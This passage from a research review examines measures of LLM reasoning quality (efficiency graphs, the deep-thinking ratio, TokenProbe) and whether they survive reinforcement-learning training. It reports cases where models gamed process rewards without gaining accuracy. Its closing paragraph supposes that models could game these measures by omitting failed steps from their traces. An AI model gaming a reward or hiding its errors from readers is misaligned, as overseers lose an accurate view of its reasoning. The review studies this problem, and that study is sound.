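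In 85 traces where DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 or Qwen3-235B solved a puzzle, efficiency had almost no correlation with token count (r = −0.05, 95% interval −0.23 to 0.13). Berdoz and colleagues conclude that token count is a poor proxy for reasoning quality. But the correlation varied by model, at −0.40 for DeepSeek and Qwen3 and +0.18 for Kimi. A lack of correlation with length is also not in itself evidence that efficiency measures reasoning quality, since a random number would be uncorrelated with length too.

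A better test of efficiency is its correlation with the share of a trace's checkable claims that are true. That correlation was +0.37 for efficiency and −0.58 for token count, so length was the stronger predictor. Berdoz and colleagues attribute length's correlation to difficulty, because harder puzzles produce longer traces with more errors. But among puzzles of the same size, which vary less in difficulty, the correlation was still between −0.32 and −0.77. Longer traces also contained more claims that checked the solution, relative to claims that supported it (r = 0.53).

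Efficiency can't yet replace length as a way to pick the right answer, because Berdoz and colleagues define it for solved puzzles. They did apply it to ten failed traces, whose average efficiency was 0.055, compared with 0.127 for 35 correct traces on puzzles of matching sizes. The gap is large, but the sample is small and the comparison is not between answers to the same puzzle.

The score also depends on how the researchers build the graph. In a manual check of 200 links between claims, 75.5% were fully correct, and most of the errors were missing premises. Repeating the extraction with five other language models barely changed the average efficiency. Choosing which claims to include mattered much more. In a stability test, the three models scored 0.95, 0.84 and 0.82 with the solution claims that a program had extracted. Without those claims, their scores were much lower and nearly equal,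 at 0.15, 0.14 and 0.15.

### Following the measures through training

None of the three papers tracks its measure across the checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run, so it is unknown whether any of the measures would have distinguished real progress from growing length in a run like R1-Zero's. The deep-thinking ratio might well have fallen as R1-Zero improved, since it fell when GPT-OSS-120B wrote longer and better responses. Kou and colleagues, by contrast, used their injected-error test to compare a model before and after zero-RL.

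*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) sorted reasoning steps into eight categories before and after reinforcement learning. Steps that did nothing to advance the solution fell from 21.4% to 14.2%, while verification, backtracking and similar behaviours rose from about 11% to 17%. The number of steps stayed about the same, but the steps got shorter, so a token count would have shown only that responses shrank. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) followed small puzzle-solving models throughout training. Their traces are explicit sequences of moves, so a program can rebuild the search tree without a language model as judge. The quality of the traces improved, but the models still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) compares base, fine-tuned and RL-trained versions of a model by clustering similar sentences into the nodes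 of a graph, which also avoids the need for a judge.

A measure that works on existing traces may stop working once training rewards it. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a training run whose only reward came from a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. That score rose rapidly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), rewarding every sentence consistent with the source text led the model to write correct sentences that added no information.

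In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by rewarding good reasoning only when the answer is correct. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 compare graphs of correct traces and trained a smaller model to predict its preferences. A wrong answer receives a reward of 0, and a correct one receives between 0.8 and 1, depending on the predicted quality of its reasoning. This raised average accuracy in three models by 2 to 4 points compared with rewarding only the answer.

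The quality score kept rising during this training, but it soon levelled off when the reward depended only on the answer. This training rewards the score directly, so the accuracy gain is better evidence that reasoning improved. The narrow range from 0.8 to 1 does not always keep the score's influence small, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a group consists of two correct answers with rewards of 0.85 and 0.95, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for one wrong answer and one right answer.

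In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) define TokenProbe as the share of tokens in a response whose log-probability is above the response's average. In existing models, higher values went with greater accuracy and shorter responses. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B in two ways that used these log-probabilities to decide which text to preserve and which to discourage. In one, TokenProbe rose from about 0.84 to above 0.92 and responses to maths problems shrank from 6,132 tokens to 1,886, but accuracy went from 62.4% to 61.0%. Training can therefore raise TokenProbe without raising accuracy. Zeng and colleagues also warn that a model can repeat an error with high confidence, and that the link between confidence and correctness can reverse after a change in training.

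The three measures at the start of this section would probably be open to similar distortion. A model could raise its deep-thinking ratio by leaving out the connecting words that stabilise early, which would make its traces harder to read without improving the mathematics. It could lower its failed-step fraction by omitting any statement that an approach had failed. Berdoz and colleagues suggest rewarding reasoning-flow efficiency alongside correctness, but they list gaming of the metric as a risk. A model could score well by leaving its unsuccessful guesses out of the trace, and readers would then be less likely to see where the reasoning went wrong.
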